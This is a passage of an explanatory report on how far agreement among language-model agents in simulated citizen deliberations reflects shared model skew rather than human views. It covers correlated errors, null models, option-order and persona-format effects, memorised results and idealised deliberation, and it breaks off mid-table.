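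The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared skew. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 points on average. Pooling their estimates would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points, which comparing the models with each other could not have revealed. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

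Newer models show a similar pattern when they judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

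### Questions without a right answer

All these studies count mistakes, which requires a correct answer to each question. Nobody can mark a vote on the road charge as a mistake in the same way. On value questions, researchers can instead compare the models with a sample of people, but this shows only that the models differ from those people, not that the models are wrong.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The descriptions come from research on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into a few basic concerns. A nationally representative sample of Americans had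 already rated the same descriptions for a study published in 2015.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. They differed most from people on loyalty. Models from different developers also differed from each other, with OpenAI's giving loyalty violations particularly low severity ratings. Comparing the models' answers could reveal this model-specific skew, but the human ratings were needed to show that models in general take disloyalty less seriously than people do.

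For most developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. If this pattern holds for other value questions, a city that chooses only the most capable models may get a larger shared skew. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on a small set of questions and a single human sample. That sample is also about ten years older than the models' answers, so some of the difference could come from changes in public opinion.

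*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can agree because they have captured what people value. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses, each based on one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among four responses at a time. How often the models chose each value correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 people from the United States.

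A correlation this high means that models and people put the values in nearly the same order, but not that they hold them equally strongly. If people chose three of the values 12%, 10% and 8% of the time and a model chose them 16%, 10% and 4% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model's preferences would be three times as strong. Huang and colleagues report that the models' scores were more extreme than the human ones. Kirgis likewise found that models and people ranked the moral violations in roughly the same order, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strength matters in a vote because it can turn a narrow human majority into near-unanimity among the agents.

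The models' average also hides how much people differ. The correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this range is sampling noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions. For a value chosen 10% of the time, that gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, so their results would look steadier even if the models were no more alike than people are.

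### How much agreement to expect from independent models

To say that models agree too much, researchers need to know how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this baseline depends on choices the researchers make. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards.

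#### Choosing a null model

A null model of independence is a description of how the answers would look if nothing linked the models except the factors that the researchers choose to allow for. Any agreement beyond this counts as excess. The simplest version allows only for accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, and both being wrong counts as agreement, they should agree with this probability:

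**p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)**

Two models that are each right 80% of the time should therefore agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions.

Now suppose both models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and each is right 60% of the time on the hard half. Both still have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. Under the simple null model, 8 points of that would count as excess agreement, although the two models' answers to any given question are independent.

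Jo and colleagues account for question difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict the chance of a correct answer. The researchers subtract this prediction from the model's score on the question, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the predicted chance was 70%, a correct answer gives +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. They then check whether these differences still rise and fall together across models. On both leaderboards, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

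A null model can also allow for other habits. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and allows for each model's tendency to favour particular answer positions. GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong answers as two of the Claude models more often than chance would explain. For the third, Claude Opus 4.7, the excess wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but this comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong.

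#### Explaining all the agreement away

Adding factors to a null model can never increase the agreement it leaves unexplained, and Jo and colleagues prove that a rich enough null model can explain all the agreement. Suppose that three models always vote the same way, in favour of 40% of proposals and against the other 60%. A researcher can explain all of this agreement by dividing the proposals into two types, one that every model is certain to support and one that every model is certain to oppose.

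The same trick works for any pattern of yes-or-no answers. Three models can give only eight combinations of answers, so eight types of question are always enough, and 64 types are enough for six models. The researchers also saw this in practice, where the leftover correlations approached zero as they let the method describe each model by more separate abilities.

A researcher can't determine from the statistics alone when to stop adding factors. Adjusting for difficulty is reasonable in an exam, since a hard question is hard for people too. For value questions, the equivalent factor would be how attractive a proposal is. But if the method estimates attractiveness from the models' own votes, a proposal counts as attractive simply because the models support it. The estimate then contains both the human result and the shared skew, and the proof has already shown that comparing models can't separate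 the two.

#### How a uniform set of models hides its uniformity

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of null model. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, they appeared nearly independent. The same models appeared correlated once the researchers added models from other developers.

If the data includes only OpenAI's models, the method can't distinguish a question that is hard for all models from one that is hard only for OpenAI's, so it treats every shared failure as a sign of a hard question. If the data also includes other models that get the question right, their answers show that it isn't so hard, and the method can then detect the failure OpenAI's models share.

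The researchers repeated the test with 57 small programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them used the same technique, a random forest, and seemed independent when the researchers analysed only those forty. Their similarity appeared as the researchers added programs of other kinds and, finally, 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent by design.

In the city's case, five similar models might support every proposal that favours public transport. The method would estimate that these proposals are attractive and that the models judge them independently. Adding several models that oppose such proposals would lower the estimate of how attractive they are and reveal the original five models' shared tendency to support them.

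Jo and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the models on HELM are independent or so alike that their similarity doesn't show. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors, the models formed two clusters. The clusters roughly followed who had made the models and which model family they were built from, rather than differences in skill between subjects such as mathematics and reading. The researchers conclude that at least some of the agreement on that leaderboard comes from the models' common origins.

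Hossain and colleagues avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty on a separate set of five smaller open models. After they allowed for difficulty, the correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This suggests that the leading models do share some weaknesses. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, so their errors may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for much stronger models.

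The framework extends easily from right and wrong answers to percentages, so the city could apply it to vote shares. Jo and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what null model would suit free text, such as an assembly's closing statement.

### When agreement grew and accuracy fell

The six simulations of the Shin-Kori poll in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* show how misleading agreement between models can be. The first row of the table gives the real panel's support for resuming construction, as a percentage of those who chose a side. The other figures are calculated from the published results for the six models. The spread is the standard deviation among the models.

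| | Before information | After information | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Average of the six models | 54.8% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| Spread among the models | 21.3 points | 13.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Distance of the average from the panel | 2.2 points | 13.8 points | 17.7 points |
| Average distance of a single model from the panel | 17.0 points | 15.8 points | 17.7 points |

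The spread between the models fell by more than two thirds, but a typical model was about as wrong after the debates as before them.

The average squared error of the models is the squared error of their average plus their variance around that average. The squared error of the average made up about 1% of the total before the agents received any information and about 90% after the debates. The total fell only slightly, so shared skew had in effect replaced most of the model-specific skew.

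If an observer treated the six models as independent estimates, the 95% interval for their average would be 32.4% to 77.2% before the debates, which includes the panel's real figure. After the debates, it would be 34.5% to 48.4%, which is entirely below 50% and more than ten points below the panel's figure.

Three of the six models come from OpenAI, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Averaging these three first, so that each of the four developers counts once, gives the same pattern. The spread falls from 24.9 to 6.9 points, and the distance from the panel grows from 1.4 to about 20.

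The models also converged in the sealed monologues, where the spread fell to 7.9 points. Part of the convergence had already happened after the agents read the summaries, which were the same for every model. The agreement was also weaker in Jang and colleagues' rerun with the fictional plant, where the spread after the debates was 12.8 points, nearly twice as large as in the original run. The city could run a similar check on its own simulations, because agreement that depends on a name may come from what the models have read about the place.

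This is a single poll, and models that agree may well be accurate on other questions. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that models can agree and still be wrong, though it doesn't show that their values caused the error.

### Choosing models that can disagree

Swapping one model for another reveals the model's influence if the result changes by more than random variation between runs can explain. An unchanged result doesn't rule out that influence, because both models may have influenced the result in the same way.

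Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models could easily have disagreed. Suppose the city adds two models with a different background from A, B and C, and their simulations average 45% and 41%. The highest and lowest results are now 21 points apart instead of 8, so at least one model must be wrong by at least 10.5 points, up from 4. The result that A, B and C seemed to share now appears to depend partly on the model. If the new models had also averaged near 58%, the city would have had more reason to trust the majority, though still no proof.

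Leading models from different developers resemble each other about as much as models from the same developer, so choosing models from different developers is not enough. Jo and colleagues recommend using what is known about models' contributors and architectures to choose a varied set. For a question about values, the city could look for models trained mainly on text in other languages, models with little or no tuning, and older or smaller models. It should also decide beforehand which kinds of agreement it considers unsurprising, and check whether its conclusion holds under several reasonable null models.

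Adding more varied models can make a panel less accurate, because a model can also differ from the leading ones by being worse. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five of the smaller models raised that to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The city should therefore check that each model can stay in character before treating its disagreement as evidence about values.

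## Whether a gap from a human group comes from the model's values or from other faults

All six simulations of the Shin-Kori poll ended with a majority for halting construction of the reactors, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The models may be biased against nuclear power, and this may have shaped their agents' conclusions. Or the models may be bad at playing Korean citizens and would have missed the panel's view on almost any subject. Either fault would produce a gap, so a government can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

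The best support for the view that a gap comes from the model's values is from Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose partisan agents drifted toward the model's default position and changed direction when the researchers retrained the model. Several papers from 2026 support the view that other faults are responsible, reporting large changes in simulated behaviour after edits unrelated to values, such as swapping the order of two options. If faults like these are common, the model's values may explain little or none of a gap.

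The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A city that blames the model's values will look for a model with different ones. But if the gap comes from the layout of the personas, the new model may react to that layout in its own way, and the city will then mistake this for a difference in values too.

### What each cause would look like in the data

| Possible cause | What would reveal it |
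|---|---|
| Option order | The outcome changes when the options swap places |
| Persona format | The outcome changes when the same facts appear as prose, a list or a table |
| Thin personas | The gap shrinks as agents receive more facts about the people they represent |
| Memorised results | The outcome changes when a familiar name disappears, or stays the same when the facts change |
| Consistency with one's own earlier text | Agents change their answers when they can no longer see what they said before |
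| Flattened variety | Agents with similar backgrounds answer alike, and majorities are larger than among people |
| The model's leanings | The gap points toward the default position on many questions, and moves when researchers retrain the model |

Some of these causes overlap. A thin persona, for example, may let the model's leanings in. An agent that sticks to its first statement also preserves whatever leaning that statement had, even though consistency itself favors no particular view. In one experiment in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none later switched. Hiding a like-minded peer's statements from the survey that recorded the agents' positions made no difference, but when the researchers hid each agent's own statements, 47% changed sides. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents had persuaded themselves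 or had treated the assigned side as an instruction.

If the agents' opinions vary too little, their vote can differ widely from the human group's even when their average opinion is exactly right. Suppose residents' views of the road charge follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above zero votes in favour. The charge then gets 60% of the vote. If the agents have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.25, it gets 84%.

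In this example, flattening enlarges the public's majority but cannot reverse it. On five of the eight Korean policy questions, the personas exaggerated the public's majority, as expected from flattening. On the other three, they had the opposite majority, so something else must have contributed.

### Option order and persona format

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a benchmark that compares groups of agents with published results from human experiments. Twelve open-weight models played five kinds of game, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and bargaining over a sum of points, in 9,115 runs.

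In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds. When Bin Tareaf changed only the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's fell by 40.

Effects this large were unusual. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to what the agents were told or how they worked, such as a self-interested persona, did so in 56 of 111. Option order is therefore worth checking in every simulation, but it is unlikely to explain every gap.

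*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how a persona's format affects agents' behavior, using models from four developers. The agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that told them to be strategic, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. The table shows the largest change in cooperation from each kind of edit.

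| Change in cooperation (percentage points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the agents' memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

These figures show why it is risky to treat a difference between models as a difference in values. Moving from the paragraph to the list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points, while no change of format moved DeepSeek's by more than 7.7. The gap between the two models therefore changed by at least 67.5 points. Two researchers who each tried only one of these formats could disagree widely about which model is more cooperative, or by how much.

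The city would have to vary the format across whole deliberations, not just test it on single agents, to know how much it matters. The same edit changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Claude and Gemini also became more sensitive to the edit when they played themselves, but DeepSeek became less sensitive.

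Earlier the same year, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposed TRAILS, a checklist for such tests. It separates changes in how a fixed setup is presented to the agents from changes to the setup itself, such as the model, the network or the rules of interaction. The newer paper adds that researchers should decide beforehand which changes ought to matter for their claim. An agent's income ought to affect its view of a road charge, but presenting the same information in bullet points should not. Ye and colleagues classify a conclusion that depends on bullet points as sensitive to the implementation.

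The model's values could still play a role despite the format effect. Ye and colleagues regard the three versions of the persona as equivalent, but a list may make the instruction to maximise one's payoff more prominent. The list may have suppressed a tendency to cooperate that GPT-5.2 showed when given the paragraph. In that case, the format would determine how strongly this tendency affects the model's choices, and both explanations would be partly right.

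### Remembered results

A model that has read about an experiment may repeat its result without responding to the situation it is given. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. A player who only wants points should now reject anything below 40, while one who copies how people play the normal game should still accept 33 or 37.

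Bin Tareaf gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, to make sure each one faced these revealing offers. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the study trained for reasoning, clearly followed the incentive. It rejected offers of 37 or less in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern better. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejection would have paid 40.

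In the ordinary game, Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer, although accepting always paid more. But neither its answers nor Qwen3-8B's depended much on how fair the offer was, so their rejection rates alone don't show that Gemma-2 cares deeply about fairness and Qwen3-8B not at all.

The same idea would work in a deliberation. Jang and colleagues replaced the Shin-Kori plant's name but kept the figures in the briefing, which said construction was 28.8% complete. Raising this figure to 95% in another run would test whether the agents respond to the facts at all. If support for finishing the reactors hardly changed, the agents would probably be repeating a familiar position on nuclear power, either their own or one they associate with Korean citizens.

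### How a shuffled list changed the explanation

Bin Tareaf's naming game shows how easily a researcher can settle on the wrong cause. Twenty-four agents meet in random pairs. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and proposes one of ten names. The group has a convention once the paired agents' names match in at least 95% of the last 50 meetings.

Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which this rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of them, and in those the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first thought the agents were reproducing a result they already knew, without negotiating.

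However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the software had replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with random names. Seven of the eight models in this test still formed a convention in all three runs, but the five that had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 meetings, so their agents did negotiate, which the original setup had hidden. The agents also seemed to share a preference for particular names, since they settled on the same name even when they saw the names in different orders. The test changed the order and the replacement rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

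If agents in a simulated assembly all immediately choose the option listed first, their agreement could look like a strong shared value. Shuffling the ballot once per run would stop the same option from always benefiting, but the agents within a run would all see the same order and might still agree too readily, so each agent needs its own order. Jang and colleagues shuffled both the ballot and the two summaries separately for each agent, so option order is unlikely to explain why all six Shin-Kori simulations favoured halting construction.

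SILICA uses small models in simple games, and its human results come mostly from university students in Western countries. Its controls also apply to larger models and policy debates, but its numbers may not.

### Knowing what people do without acting like them

A simulation can also fail because the model has wrong beliefs about the public. A model that wrongly believes most Koreans oppose nuclear power would give its agents that view even if it had no leaning of its own. Asking the model to predict the human result helps identify this problem.

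*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with simulations. The researchers built 30 tasks from classic social experiments, each of which changes one social factor, such as whether members of a group can punish those who contribute little. Eight models first predicted the direction of each effect and then played the participants. The researchers calculated the simulated effect from the agents' actions. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction.

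All eight models predicted better than they simulated. GLM-5.3 scored highest on both tasks, with 0.847 for its predictions and 0.453 for its simulations. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its simulation score only to 0.520, and that increase could be due to chance. Ignorance of how people behave therefore can't explain most of the failures.

One failure was that agents did not react to the condition the researchers had changed. In a task about online comments, an early upvote should have encouraged later readers to upvote too. In the example Zheng and colleagues describe, all twelve simulated readers upvoted a comment about library hours whether its initial score was −1, 0 or +1. The researchers suspect that training the model to please users caused this. That may count as a leaning in a broad sense, but the upvotes are not evidence of the model's view of library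 hours.

Interaction can also go wrong when individual behaviour looks right. Zheng and colleagues describe two players who each pick 0 or 1 at random and then try to match in a second round. The first player repeats their choice, and the second player sees it. If the second player copies it, they always match, and if the second player picks the other number, they never do. Either way, each player picks each number half the time, so the two cases look the same if you only count individual choices. A simulated assembly could likewise start with the right opinions and still reach the wrong result because its members react to each other in the wrong way.

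In SILICA's public-goods game, a similar problem developed over time. Contributions in the first round were close to the human level for eight of the eleven models with enough data, but by the tenth round they were close for none. People usually contribute less as the game continues, but agents run on seven of the models contributed more.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, the wording of the role-play instruction affected scores about as much as the choice of model. When they reworded the instruction for GLM-5.3's agents, keeping roughly the same meaning, the model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. With the original wording, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.453. Both ranges include chance variation, so their small difference in width means little. But a researcher who gave each model a differently worded instruction could easily have mistaken a wording effect for a difference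 between models.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that build up between a participant's beliefs, actions and interactions. Simulations did worse when there were more steps between the intervention and the outcome, which fits this account. However, the researchers coded the number of steps by hand and had no human data on the intermediate steps, so they could not locate the errors directly. They also did not measure the models' values, which could affect the result at any step.

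### An order for the checks

Researchers should first try edits that ought to make no difference, then edits that change what the agents know. They need enough repeated runs of each check to tell a real change from noise.

1. Give every agent its own random order of options and arguments.
2. Present the same personas, briefing and instructions in several formats and wordings.
3. Replace familiar names, then change the facts so that the remembered answer no longer fits.
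4. Compare the variety of individual answers with that among people, before any discussion.
5. Hide the agents' own earlier statements, and in separate runs hide everyone else's.
6. Add facts about the people the agents represent, but leave out those people's answers to the question on the ballot.
7. Ask the model to predict the human result.

The ballot order and the one-sided briefing accounted for 7 of the 14 points by which model A overstated support for the road charge in the invented city. The other 7 may come from model A's leanings or from a fault that nobody has thought to test, like the shared list in the naming game.

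If two faults affect each other, how much of the gap each appears to explain depends on which one researchers correct first. Suppose another simulation has a gap of 14 points. Correcting the persona format alone reduces it to 8, correcting the option order alone reduces it to 12, and correcting both reduces it to 4. If the researchers correct the format first, it appears to account for 6 points and the option order for 4. If they correct the option order first, it appears to account for only 2 points and the format for 8. They should therefore test each correction alone as well as both together.

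### Whether the remaining gap points toward the default position

If the model's leanings cause the remaining gap, the simulation should usually differ from the human result in the direction of the model's default position. Jang and colleagues published the figures needed to test this on the pre-debate choices of GPT-6-sol's Korean personas. The table gives the percentage choosing the first of two policies.

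| Question | People | No persona | Full persona | Gap toward the no-persona answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 68 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 43 | Yes |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 70 | 1 | 97 | No |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 12 | No |
| Flexible work or parental-leave benefits | 61 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
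| Childcare or a better curriculum | 58 | 100 | 79 | Yes |
| Tax breaks or cash support | 56 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Easier housing loans or reserved housing | 53 | 49 | 98 | No |

The gap points toward the model's default position on five of the eight questions, but chance alone would produce five or more 36% of the time. When the personas contain only sex, age, education and region, the count rises to six, and chance would produce six or more 14% of the time. Eight questions are too few to distinguish the pattern from chance unless the gap points toward the default on at least seven.

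One exception was climate technology, where GPT-6-sol always chose renewables without a persona, 76% of the time with basic demographics, and 12% of the time with a full life story. The public was split almost evenly. A leaning toward renewables can't by itself explain why the model chose them less often than the public did when given full life stories. The model may have inferred too much from details in those stories.

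The debates also give mixed results. Jang and colleagues report the necessary figures for three questions with GPT-4.1-mini and two with GPT-6-luna. On all three questions, GPT-4.1-mini's evenly split groups ended on the opposite side of public opinion from the model's default position. GPT-6-luna's groups ended on the same side as its default on both questions. A model's values may therefore explain the gap better for some models than for others.

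This test also needs an accurate human result. If a small assembly happens to show too little support for the road charge, both the simulation and the default position will look too high, and the gap will seem to point toward the default. Even with good data, the direction of the gap is only correlational evidence, so retraining the model remains the stronger test.

### What restating positions did to the Shin-Kori gap

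Jang and colleagues' reactor debates ended closer to the real panel when they added a line giving each agent its respondent's original answers. The six models' average support for resuming construction rose from 41.5% to 51.0%, compared with 59.2% in the real panel. This change of protocol cut the gap by about half, from 17.7 points to 8.2. This reduction does not establish that the protocol caused that half of the gap and the models' values caused the rest.

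But the extra line also put human answers into the simulation. According to the paper's appendix, 30–49% of the agents that received the line had chosen a different side from their respondent after reading the summaries, and 88–100% of those agents ended on the respondent's side. The 35.8% of the panel who had been undecided had no side to restate, so their agents did not receive the line.

A rough calculation shows how much this explains. Suppose that the agents with the line kept their respondents' answers, which favoured resuming by 57.0%, and that the others ended at the ordinary debate average of 41.5%:

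**0.642 × 57.0 + 0.358 × 41.5 = 51.5%**

This is close to the measured 51.0%. If the agents with the line did end at 57.0%, those without it must have ended at about 40%. If the real citizens who had already chosen a side kept it, about 63% of the undecided ones would have had to favour resuming for the panel to reach 59.2%. On these assumptions, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the agents whose opinions the model still had to supply.

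The thin personas or the short briefing could also have moved these agents toward halting construction, so the rest of the gap doesn't necessarily come from the model's values.

The model's values may still have contributed to the half of the gap that disappeared. Telling an agent what its respondent thinks corrects the agent's position whatever made it wrong. If a bias against nuclear power in the model had turned the agents against the reactors, the extra line would have corrected that too.

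A better test of the protocol would be to remind each agent of the position it had taken after reading the summaries. If all the agents then kept their positions, the average would stay at 45.5%, and the 17.7-point gap would shrink by only 4 points. To test for values, researchers would also need each model's default position on the reactors, which the published results do not include. They could easily get it by asking the models without a persona, preferably about the fictional plant as well, since all six can state what the real panel decided.

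## Whether today's human groups can check an idealised deliberation

Jang and colleagues could tell that their Shin-Kori simulations were wrong by comparing them with a panel of real citizens that had deliberated on the same reactors. No such panel exists for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they had far more knowledge, time and self-understanding than any real group has.

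Suppose the invented city wants to know what its residents would conclude about the road charge if each of them had years to study traffic, air quality and household budgets. Model A simulates this and ends with 75% in favour, while the real assembly ended at 48%. The 27 points could be what better-informed residents would really think, or they could come from model A's leaning toward road charges:

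**departure from the real group = effect of better reasoning + value imprint + other faults**

The comparison gives only the total, and even a simulated result of 48% could hide effects that cancel out.

The target is also hard to define. Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. Two careful designers could idealise the same residents in different ways and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

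### When better reasoning and the model's values look alike

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) tested a modest form of idealisation in *From Delegates to Trustees*, without any discussion between agents. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 varied American voters, and four models then voted on their behalf in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how a yes or no vote would affect the person's welfare in the short and long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

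On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term generally moved votes toward the model's default position. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On issues with an expert consensus, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, the same change generally moved votes toward the experts. Every model's default position already matched that consensus, so the shift could reflect either better reasoning or the model imposing its own view.

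The trustee votes also depended heavily on the model. The four models put support for considering race and gender in hiring and admissions at 56% to 70% as delegates, but at 26% to 95% as trustees. The voters were the same, so at least one model must have misjudged their long-term interests by more than 34 points. Between the delegate and trustee votes, support for raising tariffs fell from 64% to 3% with GPT-4o mini but rose from 63% to 99% with Claude Sonnet. Neither expert knowledge nor Claude Sonnet's own default position explains its votes, since most economists oppose higher tariffs and so did the model by default.

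A more informative test would use a model whose default position contradicts the experts. Researchers could retrain a model to oppose fluoridation and check which way its trustee votes move. That would help on questions with a well-supported answer, but abortion has no expert consensus to compare the votes with.

### Testing the levels people reach

Real groups can still test the first steps of an idealised deliberation. The city could survey residents without preparation, after a briefing, after a weekend of discussion and after several months of meetings, then compare the simulation with their answers at each stage. If the simulation can't reproduce the effect of a weekend, the city has little reason to trust its predictions for years of study. Most of the Shin-Kori simulations failed at the first stage, where people have had no preparation.

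Political scientists were using this kind of check before language models existed. To estimate what a better-informed public would think, they compare the opinions of more and less knowledgeable people with similar backgrounds, then calculate what everyone's opinions would be at the higher level of knowledge. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared such estimates with a deliberative poll of the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results, which Sturgis took as some support for both. Changes in individual opinions mostly cancelled out across the public, but collective opinion shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

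The agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses. The statistical estimate may reflect some other difference between knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people rather than an effect of knowledge, while the poll exposes people to group pressure. But the estimate relies on knowledge that some respondents already have, and the poll relies on what people can learn in the time available, so neither tests a prediction about people who know far more than anyone does now.

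### Beyond the last human test

A simulation can match people at every stage they reach and still go wrong at later stages. Designers can use surveys and recorded discussions to correct the agents at the stages people reach. Once the agents learn things that no real participant has learned, more of their reactions have to come from the model, and its leanings may have more influence.

Matching results can also come from different processes. For *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models about proposals from earlier deliberative polls, or about travel as a control. Across the proposals, the average changes of opinion after the policy conversations correlated with those in the polls, while the control group's changes did not. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conversations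 left it almost unchanged. The researchers caution that similar changes of opinion don't imply the same mechanism. Their participants were real people, but the same problem could arise with simulated ones.

Even without any human result, the city can retrain model A and check whether the sensitivity slope rises with the level of idealisation, which would be a warning sign. Suppose the slope is 0.25 when the agents have as much information as the real assembly and 0.6 in the fully idealised version. With model A's default position at 78% and a neutral point of 50%, the value imprint would grow from 7 points to about 17. The model's leanings would then matter most where the city has no people to compare with. If the slope stayed low, the city would have less reason to worry about those leanings, though the agents could still be reasoning badly.

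### Carrying a measured skew over to new questions

If nobody can measure the skew of an idealised deliberation, a designer might measure it elsewhere and subtract it. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that uncorrected survey simulations were consistently biased, and that correcting them with a small set of human responses reduced the bias to below 5%. In its simplest form, the method compares simulated and real answers for a sample of people, then subtracts the average difference from the simulated result for everyone. This requires human answers to the same question, which don't exist for an idealised deliberation, so the designer has to borrow the correction from other questions.

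The Korean personas in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* show why a simple average is a poor correction. On the eight policy questions, the percentage of personas choosing position A differed from the human percentage by +22, −11, +27, −39, +39, +21, −45 and +45 points. The average is +7, but the A and B labels are arbitrary. On financial support for families, A was tax breaks and B was cash. Swapping them would turn that question's −45 into +45 and raise the average to +19. Depending on how all eight questions were labelled, the average could be as high as +31 or as low as −31 with the same answers.

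The correction fails even with the published labels. Correcting each question by the average gap on the other seven raises the mean absolute gap from 31 points to about 33.

To make a meaningful correction, researchers need a common value scale, such as how far each option favours government action over private choice, and they have to place the questions on it before they see the gaps. There are 128 ways to orient eight questions relative to one another, and one of them gives every gap the same sign, so a scale chosen afterwards can make almost any errors look like a consistent bias. Some questions, such as the choice between renewable energy and recycling technology, have no obvious place on such a scale. Researchers could instead orient each question by the model's answer without a persona, but the average gap is then only 3 points toward that answer, too small to correct errors of 31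 points.

More flexible methods may do better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a correction that predicts the model's error from the features of each case. With enough data, it converges on the right result if researchers learn the error accurately and from cases like those they want to correct. Training can also carry over to new questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two models on about 2.9 million survey responses and reduced prediction error on unseen experiments by 26% and 30% relative to GPT-4o. Researchers should test any method on questions they did not use to develop it.

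An idealised deliberation adds another difficulty, because the correction must still hold at a level of reflection where nobody has measured the skew. The Shin-Kori poll allows an easy version of this test, because the same agents answer the same question at two stages. The table shows each model's gap after the debates minus its gap before the agents received information. Gaps are in percentage points above or below the real panel's support for resuming construction.

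| Model | Gap before information | Gap after debate | Gap after debate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | −10.0 | −15.0 | −5.0 |
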